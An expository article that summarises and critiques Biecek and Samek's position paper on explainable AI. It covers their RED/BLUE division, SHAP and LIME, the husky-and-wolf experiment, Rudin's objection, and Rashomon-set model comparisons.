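# "Explain to Question not to Justify": Biecek and Samek's position paper on the purpose of explainable AI

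## The paper and its division of explainable AI

*Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024) is a position paper by Przemysław Biecek and Wojciech Samek on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), which aims to show how or why an AI model produces its outputs. Biecek and Samek argue that the field has mixed up two kinds of work with different goals. What they call BLUE XAI explains models to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions, such as bank customers and patients. RED XAI explains models to developers, auditors and researchers, who want to find a model's faults or learn something from it. Their thesis is that researchers have under-explored RED XAI and that the safety of AI systems depends on it. They draw on the literature and on examples, and report no experiments of their own.

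### What explainable AI does

The field grew as models became harder to understand. Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains* recounts that after the rise of deep learning in 2012, models became far more complex and their inner workings more opaque. A large neural network computes its output from millions or billions of numbers learned in training, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it made a particular decision. Researchers call such a model a black box. High accuracy does not satisfy everyone who has to deal with one. The blog post *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) gives the example of a student whom a model rates as unready for graduate school, and who will probably want a reason.

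A common form of explanation is feature attribution, which scores each input feature for its contribution to the model's output. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of dying of Covid-19 from age and whether the patient has diabetes. Its average prediction over all patients is 4 per cent, and it predicts 16 per cent for one 80-year-old with diabetes (these numbers are invented). An attribution divides the difference of 12 percentage points between the two features, and might assign 8 points to age and 4 to diabetes.

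SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, arrives at such scores with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among the players who produced it. The method measures how far the prediction moves when a feature joins those already known, and averages the result over every order in which the features can join. Say the model predicts 10 per cent on average when only the patient's age is known, and 6 per cent when only the diabetes is. If age comes first, it adds 6 points (from 4 to 10) and diabetes adds another 6. If diabetes comes first, it adds 2 points and age adds 10. The averages are 8 for age and 4 for diabetes. For a model with a set *F* of features, the general formula for the score of feature *i* is

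$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *v(S)* is the expected prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The scores always add up to the gap between this prediction and the average one. The number of subsets doubles with every extra feature, so for many models software can only estimate the sum.

LIME, from a 2016 paper by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, approximates the black box with a simpler model. It makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, runs the black box on each, and fits the simpler model, usually a linear one with few features, to the results. Copies that resemble the original record get more weight. The simpler model's coefficients are the explanation. They approximate how the black box treats records like this patient's, but may be quite wrong for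 another patient. The user chooses how many features the simpler model may keep.

Attributions in medical research look much like the invented one. In *The predictive power of data*, a case–control study of Covid-19 mortality, the researchers computed SHAP values for an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Positive values move the prediction towards death and negative values towards survival. These values describe the model's behaviour, but they don't show whether diabetes itself raises the risk or is merely associated with something that does.

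### The authors and the versions of the paper

Biecek is a full professor at both the University of Warsaw and the Warsaw University of Technology, where he leads the research group MI2.AI. On his website, *AI is broken, and we are here to fix it*, he lists DALEX, a software package for interpreting and checking models, among his main contributions. Samek is a professor at the Technical University of Berlin and jointly heads the AI department of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, according to the institute's page *Wojciech Samek*. He and Klaus-Robert Müller led the team that developed layer-wise relevance propagation in 2015, an attribution method that traces a neural network's output back through its layers to the input. Biecek and Samek both make tools of the kind RED XAI would use, so they have a professional stake in the case for more such work.

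Biecek and Samek posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 21 February 2024, revised it on 28 June and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July. It appears in the proceedings as *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, in volume 235 of the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, pages 3996–4006.

Both versions of "Explain to Question not to Justify" make the same division into RED and BLUE, but the June revision states the thesis more plainly. In February, Biecek and Samek separated the two cultures and then "also" argued that RED XAI was under-explored. In the revision, they explicitly made that argument the paper's position and said they want methods for extracting knowledge from models that perform well, and for finding and fixing bugs in models that do not. They also added a figure about a Covid-19 model and short passages headed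 "Purple XAI" and "Secret sauce", the latter on companies that may keep their RED methods to themselves. They write that their discussion section takes up topics from the review process. Since Purple XAI concerns methods that belong to both colours, reviewers may well have doubted how cleanly the field divides.

### RED XAI and BLUE XAI

Biecek and Samek list five fallacies they see in the field, then compare the two cultures on four questions.

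| | RED XAI | BLUE XAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why do people make explanations? | To research data, explore models and debug models | For responsible models, legal issues, trust in predictions and ethical issues |
| When do people use them? | Mostly while training a model | Mostly once the model is making predictions for users |
| Who reads them? | Model developers, AI researchers and other power users | Lay users, customers and patients |
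| What makes them good? | They are faithful to model and data, and someone can act on them | They are simple and easy to understand |

The names are acronyms of the purposes. RED stands for research, explore and debug, and BLUE stands for responsi**B**le, **L**egal, tr**U**st and **E**thics.

The colours also come from computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find weaknesses that its owners can then repair, and a blue team defends it. The analogy suits the red side well, since a developer who looks for the cases in which a model fails does much the same job as a hired attacker. It suits the blue side less well, because a bank customer who reads why a model turned down her loan is not defending anything and may want the explanation to contest the decision.

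Biecek and Samek take the word "culture" from the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 paper *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. Breiman saw a growing gap between statisticians who wanted to understand their data and those who wanted algorithms that predict well, and he wrote to draw his colleagues towards practical problems that the first group had overlooked. Biecek and Samek also borrow the structure of his argument, describing two groups and arguing for the one they think gets too little attention. But Breiman sorted researchers by how they build models, whereas Biecek and Samek sort explanations into RED and BLUE largely by who reads them, so the same researcher can produce both kinds.

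The last of the four rows matters most in practice because its two standards can conflict. A LIME explanation with three features is easy for a patient to understand, but if the model used thirty, a developer who sees only three may miss the one that causes the problem. For this reason, Biecek and Samek accept complexity on the RED side, where they assume a reader with strong analytical skills who wants depth and needs to know whether the explanation faithfully reflects how the model works. On the BLUE side, they assume a reader with little technical background, and the main question becomes whether the user believes the system.

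Oddly, though, faithfulness appears only in the RED column. A simple explanation that misstates what the model did won't help a customer contest a refusal, and it could lead her to argue about the wrong thing. She needs faithfulness as much as the developer does, in a form she can read. Even in the RED column, the word covers both faithfulness to the model and faithfulness to the data. If a disease is linked to death in the data but the model ignores it, an explanation faithful to the model gives the disease a score of zero, which would mislead a researcher who wants to learn about the data.

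The table's row on timing describes a tendency. Biecek and Samek place RED XAI mostly in training, but they also include in its audience people who work on a finished model without access to its training data or internal parameters. They note in the table's caption that it shows typical perspectives and that many applications have elements of both.

### The Covid-19 model

In the revision, Biecek and Samek added the example of a hypothetical model that estimates a person's risk of dying of Covid-19. A health service could use it to decide who gets the vaccine first. Biecek had taught with a similar model in a workshop, *Explanation is a process*, where the aim was to build a score that sorts patients by risk rather than to predict who would survive.

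Biecek and Samek's BLUE perspective on this model is that of a patient or a doctor, who will not trust the ranking without transparency. A 60-year-old in the middle of the queue might ask which facts about her put her there, and whether correcting her medical record would move her up. Her doctor might ask whether the score makes clinical sense for her. There are also legal and ethical questions, such as whether a health service may rank people by age at all. An attribution for a single patient partly answers the question of which facts determined her place. It does little to settle whether ranking by age is acceptable, because that question is more about the rules for using the model than about how it calculates scores.

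The RED perspective covers what people can learn from the model and how they can test and repair it. A developer would want to know whether the score works equally well for all groups of patients and what it is based on. Suppose one hospital took in the most severe cases and the training data include a hospital code. The model could then predict deaths quite well from the code. This would be a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps prediction in the training data but fails elsewhere. The model would misjudge patients as soon as the health service used it in another region. The patient in the queue has little chance of noticing this from her own explanation, but a developer who compares explanations for thousands of patients is more likely to notice it.

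A medical researcher reads the same model to learn about the disease. Biecek and Samek point out that little was known about Covid-19 when it was new, so a model that had found regularities in the case records could be a source of information. Thakur, Meza-Torres and colleagues, in *Prediction of COVID-19 hospitalisation, ICU admission or death following ChAdOx1 vaccination*, trained an XGBoost model on English primary-care records and used SHAP to identify what predicts severe illness after two doses of the vaccine. Obesity and chronic heart, respiratory and kidney disease were the main predictors. This agreed with the medical literature, which supports the model but adds little new knowledge. The researchers also suggest that such models could help identify people who should get a booster first. The SHAP values were computed for research, but they could also influence a decision that a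 patient would want explained.

### How firmly the division holds

Biecek and Samek base their two cultures of explainable AI on two goals they find in work on explanation, and they allow that there may be more. One goal is trust that a model operates in line with human norms. The other is high accuracy that lasts after deployment, when the data may drift or someone may try to fool the model. Their abstract calls the field's goals "incompatible" and the two cultures "complementary". These descriptions are consistent if the goals clash when reviewers demand that one method meet all of them, and stop clashing once each method has its own purpose. Two categories may be enough to resolve that dispute, but they are too few to cover everyone who reads explanations.

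The doctor in the Covid-19 example is hard to place. The table lists lay users, customers and patients as the BLUE audience, and a doctor is a layperson in machine learning but not in medicine. An explanation simple enough for the patient could leave out what the doctor is able to judge. An auditor who checks a credit model for discrimination is just as hard to place. Biecek and Samek count auditing as RED, and the work takes technical skill, but its purpose is legal and ethical, a kind of purpose that belongs in the BLUE column.

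Biecek and Samek address such overlaps with Purple XAI, their name for methods that both developers and end users can use. They give SHAP as the most popular example. They also mention a possible Yellow XAI, for work on processes, frameworks and benchmarks that evaluate XAI methods without a defined audience. They write that each community should have clear objectives, however many colours people add.

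Biecek and Samek give purple XAI only one short paragraph, but it is an important concession. If the best-known method in the field serves both audiences, then RED and BLUE describe purposes better than they describe methods, and nobody can classify a technique as RED or BLUE without knowing who will use it and for what. LIME is also hard to classify. Biecek and Samek cite the LIME paper as an influential RED work for its memorable picture of a husky that a model misclassified, but the paper's title begins "Why Should I Trust You?", and the U in BLUE stands for trust.

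Even when both audiences use a method, they may not both understand what it shows them. Early in their paper, Biecek and Samek warn that even SHAP and LIME may be very hard to follow without technical knowledge. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* points to evidence that people who rely on SHAP frequently misunderstand it. On that evidence, SHAP is purple in the sense that both audiences use it, but its value to lay users is doubtful.

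The paper's thesis is milder than its title, "Explain to Question not to Justify", which sounds like a call to give up justification for questioning. Biecek and Samek ask for more methods with which experts can question models, and they hold that this research can proceed independently of BLUE XAI. They do not ask anyone to stop explaining decisions to users, nor do they reduce BLUE XAI to justification. They say an explanation should help a user accept or challenge a decision, and the patient who disputes her place in the vaccine queue is also questioning the model. The title does oppose a view that some researchers hold, since they define the whole field by justification. Lahaye (2024), in the lecture slides *Explainable AI*, quotes a definition by Ehsan and colleagues on which XAI aims to provide "human-understandable justifications" for a system's behaviour.

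## The case for explaining models in order to question them

### The argument and its premises

Biecek and Samek begin with what they call a crisis of explainable AI. Examples of flawed models keep piling up, yet the field that should help to find the flaws is confused about its goals. They quote the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who complains that papers on interpretability hint at trust, fairness or causality, and that half of them then produce a set of feature scores. Their argument, which they do not set out in steps, runs roughly as follows:

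1. Work on explanation pursues goals that no single method can meet, chiefly simplicity for lay users and depth for developers.
2. Reviewers nonetheless tend to judge every method by the standards that suit lay users.
3. This makes complex tools for developers hard to publish, and researchers build too few of them.
4. Safe AI needs those tools, because developers are the people who can find a model's faults and repair them.
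5. Researchers should therefore treat the questioning of models as a line of work of its own, with its own standards.

The argument for building these tools holds even if the claim about reviewers is wrong. If developers lack tools that safety requires, that is a reason to build them, whatever caused the shortage. The argument would fail if the tools were already plentiful or did little to make models safer.

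### Five alleged fallacies

Biecek and Samek attribute the misplaced standards to five mistaken beliefs about explainable AI. They quote nobody who defends these beliefs outright, and they accept that the goal behind each one can be desirable in some situations.

Biecek and Samek argue against dividing models into interpretable ones and black boxes. Linear regression and decision trees usually count as interpretable, but they say a linear model with as few as ten parameters is already difficult to analyse, and real applications often have hundreds or thousands. They also think the label "interpretable" does harm, because it suggests that a transparent model must be correct and free of bias. They are right about size, though few specialists would disagree. The computer scientist Rudin makes a well-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for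 High Stakes Decisions* (2018), but still describes a spectrum, ranging from models whose variables a person can grasp together to models with only a light constraint on their form.

The search for a single best method is another of the five. Papers often list desirable properties and then introduce a method that has them. The SHAP paper's list includes local accuracy, meaning that the scores add up, and the LIME paper's includes the use of few features. Each method does well by its own list, and a reader may conclude that researchers are looking for a single best one. Biecek and Samek object that different methods answer different questions. One may show how much a feature contributed to a prediction, another how far the prediction would move if the feature changed slightly. In the Covid-19 model, age could contribute a great deal to an 80-year-old's score even if one more year would barely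 change it. A developer may want to know both, and would then need more than one method.

The belief in a "true explanation" affects how researchers score explanation methods. Suppose a model detects tumours in chest x-rays, and researchers treat a radiologist's outline of each tumour as the correct explanation. They score a method by how much the area it highlights overlaps with the outline. But the model may have relied on something else. Rudin mentions a neural network that picked up the word "portable" on x-ray images, which describes the equipment rather than the patient's condition. A method that highlighted this word would score close to zero even though it revealed a fault the developer needs to know about, while a method that always highlighted the lungs would score better and conceal the fault.

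Biecek and Samek add that for some problems nobody can construct such a mask, and that some decisions have several equally valid explanations. They accept scoring explanations against a known answer in highly controlled settings, and cite a benchmark that Samek helped to build. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, draw the distinction more precisely by separating correctness, which is how faithfully an explanation reflects the model, from coherence, which is how well it agrees with what people already know or believe. Comparison with a tumour mask measures coherence. Across 312 papers that introduced explanation methods, they found that researchers measured coherence more often than correctness, so the worry about masks has some basis.

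Even so, this fallacy should be read narrowly. Biecek and Samek want RED explanations to be faithful, which requires some fact about what the model computes that an explanation can get right or wrong. Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, goes further and holds that causal structure provides a ground truth for explanations. The tumour mask is a poor standard because it records a fact about the patient, while the explanation is supposed to describe the model.

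The remaining two beliefs concern users. Biecek and Samek write that many reviewers treat a user study as the ultimate validation and expect one in every paper with a new method. They attribute this to the lack of agreed ways to evaluate explanations. End users never see the explanations a developer uses while building a model, so there is little point in asking them about those explanations. A study can also mislead if it has the wrong participants, such as inexperienced medical students when the method is meant for expert radiologists. Biecek and Samek would ask instead whether a method brings a measurable benefit, which may differ for a lay user, a radiologist and a developer. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* has a stricter version of this test. Anyone who proposes a method should name a task it improves and give a model of how people would use it to do better.

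Finally, the belief that explanations exist to raise users' trust assumes that all users are willing and able to read them, and it leaves out developers. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, had already defined explainability relative to an audience and listed purposes other than trust. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) had also warned that a field without clear purposes could become a "trustwashing machine".

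### What reviewers ask for

The argument depends most on the belief about user studies, which is supposed to explain how lay users' standards hold back developers' tools. Biecek and Samek support this belief with two papers on debugging models, both from Samek's research group. They do not report what reviewers said about either paper, and one of them appeared in a journal.

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) counted how many papers on explainable AI include human studies. They found 18,254 papers on the subject in the research database Scopus, including preprints but not reviews or workshop papers. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. The team read these, excluded 16 as off topic and found some form of human study in 128, or 0.7 per cent of the 18,254.

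This seems to conflict with the complaint, since far more papers should contain a user study if reviewers routinely required one for publication. But Biecek and Samek are complaining about what reviewers ask for, which a count of papers doesn't measure. Some authors refuse and publish anyway. Others give up after a rejection, and their work either never appears or is counted among the 4,394 preprints with no record that a reviewer wanted a study.

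The figure is also too low. Suh and colleagues searched for "user" or "human" followed by words such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study", so they would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh's team found. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7 per cent.

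The share of papers with user studies is higher in narrower samples. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 method papers from twelve prominent conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 22 per cent had a user study, and the share stayed at around a fifth over the years. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found user studies in 55 of 238 papers. The conference figure is the better test of the complaint because all of those papers had passed peer review. Nearly four in five had no user study, so reviewers cannot have made one a general requirement, although they may often ask for one.

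Hertzmann (2023) reports in *The Curse of Performative User Studies* that reviewers in computer graphics and vision often demand user studies, apparently without considering what the studies would add, particularly when a task is hard to benchmark. In one case with public reviews, two reviewers believed a technique was valuable but wanted to reject the paper because it lacked a user study. The author added one, and the area chair, who made the decision, scolded the reviewers. Explanation methods are also hard to benchmark, so the same complaint plausibly applies to explainable AI.

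Researchers also disagree about what reviewers should ask for. Pičulin and colleagues consider user studies essential because explainable AI is ultimately meant to satisfy society's needs. They find most existing studies weak, often with no baseline or placebo explanation for comparison, and call for better ones. Suh and colleagues want reviewers to push back on claims of explainability made with little or no evidence, though they think some work on scientific discovery needs no broad human study because experts can check the findings directly. In an article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Suh's co-author Hosea Siu demands testing for anything "meant to be interpreted, understood, and trusted by a real person", which would include tools for developers. Biecek and Samek have a good case against testing a debugging tool on bank customers, but their argument doesn't justify skipping tests on developers.

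### The husky and the wolf

Biecek and Samek's example of influential RED work included such a test. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They picked 20 training images in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did, so the classifier learned a spurious correlation. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

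The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, which were correct except for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then the students saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which showed the parts of each image that had mattered most, and answered the same questions. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student had mentioned the snow or background.

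| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

LIME succeeded in this experiment because it lowered participants' trust in the model, which would count as a failure if the purpose of an explanation were to raise trust. The experiment was also a user study with participants who suited the task, and it provides better evidence for LIME as a debugging tool than the husky picture alone.

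This is still modest evidence, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. They had no comparison group that saw the photographs twice without explanations, so some students may have noticed the snow only because they looked again. The fault was also easy to recognise, and the researchers had planted it, whereas a developer usually does not know whether a model has a fault.

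*LIMEtree* (2020) raises a doubt about LIME itself. LIME makes altered copies of an image by covering parts of it. If it covers snow with the snow's average colour, the patch still looks like snow and the prediction may hardly change. Black patches can produce a different explanation. *LIMEtree* demonstrates this on the husky photograph, but with a general image classifier. The deliberately bad classifier did rely on snow or a light background, as its predictions on the 60 further images had shown.

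Two other experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues make the distinction between RED and BLUE audiences less clear. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, without looking for machine-learning experts. Some of these workers compared two classifiers that sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. The original classifier used accidental clues such as authors' names, and a cleaned version lacked many of these clues. The original scored 94.0 per cent on the standard test and the cleaned version 88.6, but on web pages from elsewhere the original scored 57.3 per cent and the cleaned version 69.0. The workers saw explanations from both and were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world, even though it had the lower test score.

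Other workers marked words that the original classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work and produced a classifier that did much better on the web pages. The workers were debugging a model, which is a RED purpose, although Biecek and Samek's table puts lay users in the BLUE audience. Debugging does not always require complex explanations or expert readers.

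### How much RED XAI there is

Biecek and Samek base their claim that researchers have under-explored RED XAI on highly cited reviews from the previous year, which they found through Google Scholar. They name eleven, one of which dates from 2022 rather than 2023. They give no search terms, citation threshold or count of the reviews they considered, and someone else could easily have picked a different set. Most of the eleven reviews focus on trust, fairness or non-technical readers. Only two are clearly RED, one on medical imaging and one on using explanations to improve models, and Samek is a co-author of the second.

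Reviews are an indirect measure in any case, because they show what reviewers chose to emphasise. A review about trust may still describe dozens of methods that developers use. Sorting the research papers themselves by purpose would be better. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. It used a language model to analyse 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 77 per cent proposed new methods. The figure does not separate RED from BLUE, but it makes a general shortage of methods unlikely. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, see a different problem in that people often discard explanations without acting on them.

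In companies, the RED purpose seems to have dominated for years. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Where organisations used explanations, the readers were mostly engineers who wanted to debug or check a model, and seldom the people its decisions affected. Most data scientists who did not yet use such tools struggled to debug poor performance, for instance to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs. These findings support Biecek and Samek's belief that developers want help. But the engineers favoured feature-importance scores, most often Shapley values, the basis of the SHAP method that Biecek and Samek call purple. Perhaps debugging with general-purpose methods is common, but methods made especially for debugging are scarce.

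In the passage headed "Secret sauce", Biecek and Samek suggest why RED methods might be less visible. BLUE explanations go to users, so the public soon sees them. But a company with a tool that helps it build better models may keep the tool private, to protect its advantage over competitors or for security. This is plausible, but it weakens their main evidence, because if companies keep many such methods private, we cannot tell from public reviews how much RED work exists.

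Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, describes an attempt to check a similar idea, that the impactful applications were hidden in industry or in applied fields. Those who conducted the survey of 617 papers questioned researchers in companies and universities. The respondents were somewhat optimistic about their tools, but any value they got came in ad hoc ways, and they could not quantify it. The answers give no sign of undisclosed proven methods, though respondents may not have revealed trade secrets.

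### Rudin's objection

Rudin questions whether anyone should explain black boxes at all. For high-stakes decisions such as bail and parole, she would use models that people can understand directly. She treats an explanation as a second model that imitates most of what the black box does, and argues that it must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. If an explanation is correct 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader does not know which ones. Even an explanation that closely matches the black box's predictions may use different features to reach them.

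Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simpler model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations. As an alternative to COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors, she presents three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else, they predict no arrest. The rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, and a judge can read them in a few seconds. Rudin suggests a possible ban on deploying black boxes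 for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

Biecek and Samek answer that Rudin's criticism concerns the aims of BLUE XAI. As they read her, she objects to explanations that mask or justify models that may not work, and they agree that explanations can give lay users unfounded trust. RED XAI, by contrast, is meant to find faults in models, so they would use it on every type of model, especially in high-stakes decisions.

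The reply is too quick, because Rudin says her paper is about troubleshooting models as well as high-stakes decisions, and troubleshooting is debugging. She argues that poor explanations can make a black box very hard to troubleshoot, and that a developer who relies on one has two models to troubleshoot. An inaccurate explanation could lead the developer to investigate the wrong feature, or make a faulty model look sound, even when the purpose is RED. Biecek and Samek also don't say why anyone should keep a black box and debug it when three rules work as well.

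A developer can treat an explanation as a hint and test it, for instance by editing the snow out of a photograph and running the classifier again, but a defendant cannot do that with COMPAS. Interpretable models can have faults too, so somebody has to examine them. Rudin concedes that the "portable" fault would have been noticed with an interpretable model "or even an explainable model". Her claim that interpretable models are equally accurate is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as age and prior arrests. For images, she says only that researchers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

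### Foundation models

A model made of three rules cannot do what a large language model does. Large language models are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and people reuse for many tasks. Biecek and Samek make their most direct argument about safety when they discuss these models. A bank that builds a credit model knows what the model is for and can test it on past loans. The developers of a foundation model cannot test every use, because people think of many uses only once the model is available. More uses mean more potential safety problems, so Biecek and Samek conclude that there is a greater need to explore and debug the model.

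Biecek and Samek expect BLUE and RED researchers to approach the problem differently. BLUE researchers start from human values and build benchmarks to check, for example, whether a model is truthful or avoids hate speech. Such a benchmark can cover only situations that its makers thought of. RED researchers want to understand the model in order to control it. Biecek and Samek cite a 2022 study in which Meng and colleagues edited facts in a GPT model to learn how it stores them, and suggest that this knowledge could help developers make a model forget a fact. They also cite work by Nanda and colleagues, who studied small models as a way to understand large ones. That work examined grokking, in which a network that has only memorised its training examples learns, after much more training, to handle new ones.

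The argument that developers need more than benchmarks is good, but the argument that explanation methods can meet that need is weaker. Editing a fact in a model is very different from predicting how the model will behave in a use nobody has foreseen. Unforeseen uses are also a problem for many RED methods, because an attribution explains one prediction on one input, and the developer has not yet seen the inputs that will cause trouble. Methods that describe a mechanism inside the model are more promising, because the same mechanism may operate when the use changes. But Biecek and Samek give no example of such a method revealing a danger in a foundation model that ordinary testing had missed.

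## The research the paper proposes and the authors' sequel

Biecek and Samek propose five directions for RED XAI: combining explanations, building shared benchmarks and tools, exploring models without a fixed question, comparing several good models, and using explanations in science. They offer these as examples and hope other researchers will add to them.

### Tools for examining one model

If no single method is best, a developer should put several explanations of the same model side by side. The February version of the paper illustrates this with a model that estimates a footballer's market value from FIFA data. Four views help the developer to understand the role of age:

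- Shapley values give the contribution of age to the estimate for one player.
- A *ceteris paribus* profile traces how that estimate would change if the player were older or younger and everything else stayed the same.
- Variable importance measures how much the model relies on age overall.
- A chart of the age distribution gives the number of players of each age in the data.

The chart helps the developer judge the other views, although it does not explain the model. For example, if the data contain hardly any 40-year-olds, the profile is unreliable at that age. Biecek and Samek leave open how a developer should choose among dozens of possible views, or what to do when two seem to conflict.

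Biecek and Samek cite the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which the credit-scoring company FICO ran in 2018, as an example of a benchmark. They concede that no simple algorithm scored the explanations, but say the competition inspired many interesting results. They would like contests as influential as the Netflix Prize, for film recommendations, or CASP, in which teams predict protein structures. Entries in those contests could be compared with correct answers. Organisers of a debugging contest would probably have to plant faults in models and count how many each team found, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

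Biecek and Samek also want a standard toolbox, comparable to the scikit-learn library in ordinary machine learning. It could build on iNNvestigate for image models, DALEX for tabular data and Quantus for evaluating explanations. Biecek co-developed DALEX, and Samek co-wrote the papers on iNNvestigate and Quantus.

Benchmarks miss unforeseen faults, so Biecek and Samek want developers to adopt an explorer's mindset and look for "unknown unknowns", patterns that nobody suspected. One way is to compute explanations for many inputs and use software to group similar explanations, as Dreyer, Samek and colleagues did in 2023. Such a group might reveal the Covid-19 model's reliance on the hospital code. This works only if the explanations reflect the fault. Biecek and Samek want more automated checks of this kind, but they expect exploration to remain creative work and want machine-learning courses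 to teach it.

### Comparing models that predict equally well

An explanation of one model does not show whether another equally accurate model would use the same information. Breiman raised this problem in the 2001 paper from which Biecek and Samek take the idea of two cultures. He considered linear regressions that each used five of 30 variables and found several that had similar errors but used different variables. He named the phenomenon after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses describe the same event differently.

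Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, made the idea measurable. Take a class of models *F* and a loss *L(f)*, the average error of model *f*. If *f\** is the best model in the class, the Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is at most ε higher:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

To measure how much a model relies on variable *j*, they shuffle its values among the cases, so that the variable no longer carries information about the outcome, and see how much the loss rises. Writing the loss after shuffling as *L<sub>j</sub>(f)*, the model's reliance on the variable is

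$$MR_j(f) = L_j(f) - L(f)$$

Model class reliance is the range of this number across the Rashomon set:

$$MCR_j(\varepsilon) = \Bigl[\min_{f \in R(\varepsilon)} MR_j(f),\ \max_{f \in R(\varepsilon)} MR_j(f)\Bigr]$$

Fisher and colleagues mainly use the ratio of the two losses, but they also give the difference, which still works when a model makes no errors.

A small example shows how wide the range can be. Let the outcome *y* be 1 or −1 with equal chance, and let two variables, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, always equal *y*. The models *wx*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *w*)*x*<sub>2</sub>, with *w* between 0 and 1, all predict *y* perfectly, so they all belong to the Rashomon set even if ε is zero.

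Shuffling *x*<sub>1</sub> replaces it with an unrelated value that is also 1 or −1. Half the time the new value equals *y*, and the prediction is still correct. The other half, it differs from *y* by 2, so the prediction is off by 2*w* and the squared error is 4*w*². The average squared error rises from 0 to 2*w*², so the importance of *x*<sub>1</sub> is 0 in the model with *w* = 0 and 2 in the model with *w* = 1. A developer who happened to train the first model would conclude that *x*<sub>1</sub> is useless, although a model that uses only *x*<sub>1</sub> predicts just as well.

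The importance of *x*<sub>2</sub> is 2(1 − *w*)², which also runs from 0 to 2. Whenever one variable has an importance of 0, the other has an importance of 2, so a good model needs at least one of them. Looking at the two ranges separately could suggest that it needs neither. Dong and Rudin (2019) avoid this mistake in *Variable Importance Clouds* by recording the importance of all variables together for each good model. The range also depends on which models the analyst allows. If *w* could be 3, the model 3*x*<sub>1</sub> − 2*x*<sub>2</sub> would predict perfectly too, and the importance of *x*<sub>1</sub> would be 18.

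Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, the proprietary score that Rudin discusses. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they asked how much a model could rely on race and sex while still imitating its scores well. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one model that imitates COMPAS well relies on those variables as much as COMPAS does, and it does not rule out a smaller influence.

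Biecek and Samek see two uses for such comparisons. A developer with several equally accurate models can choose among them for other reasons, such as robustness or less discrimination. A researcher can learn whether the data support one description or several. The simplest case compares the model in use, the "champion", with a newly trained "challenger". A bank, for example, could look for customers whom the two models treat differently.

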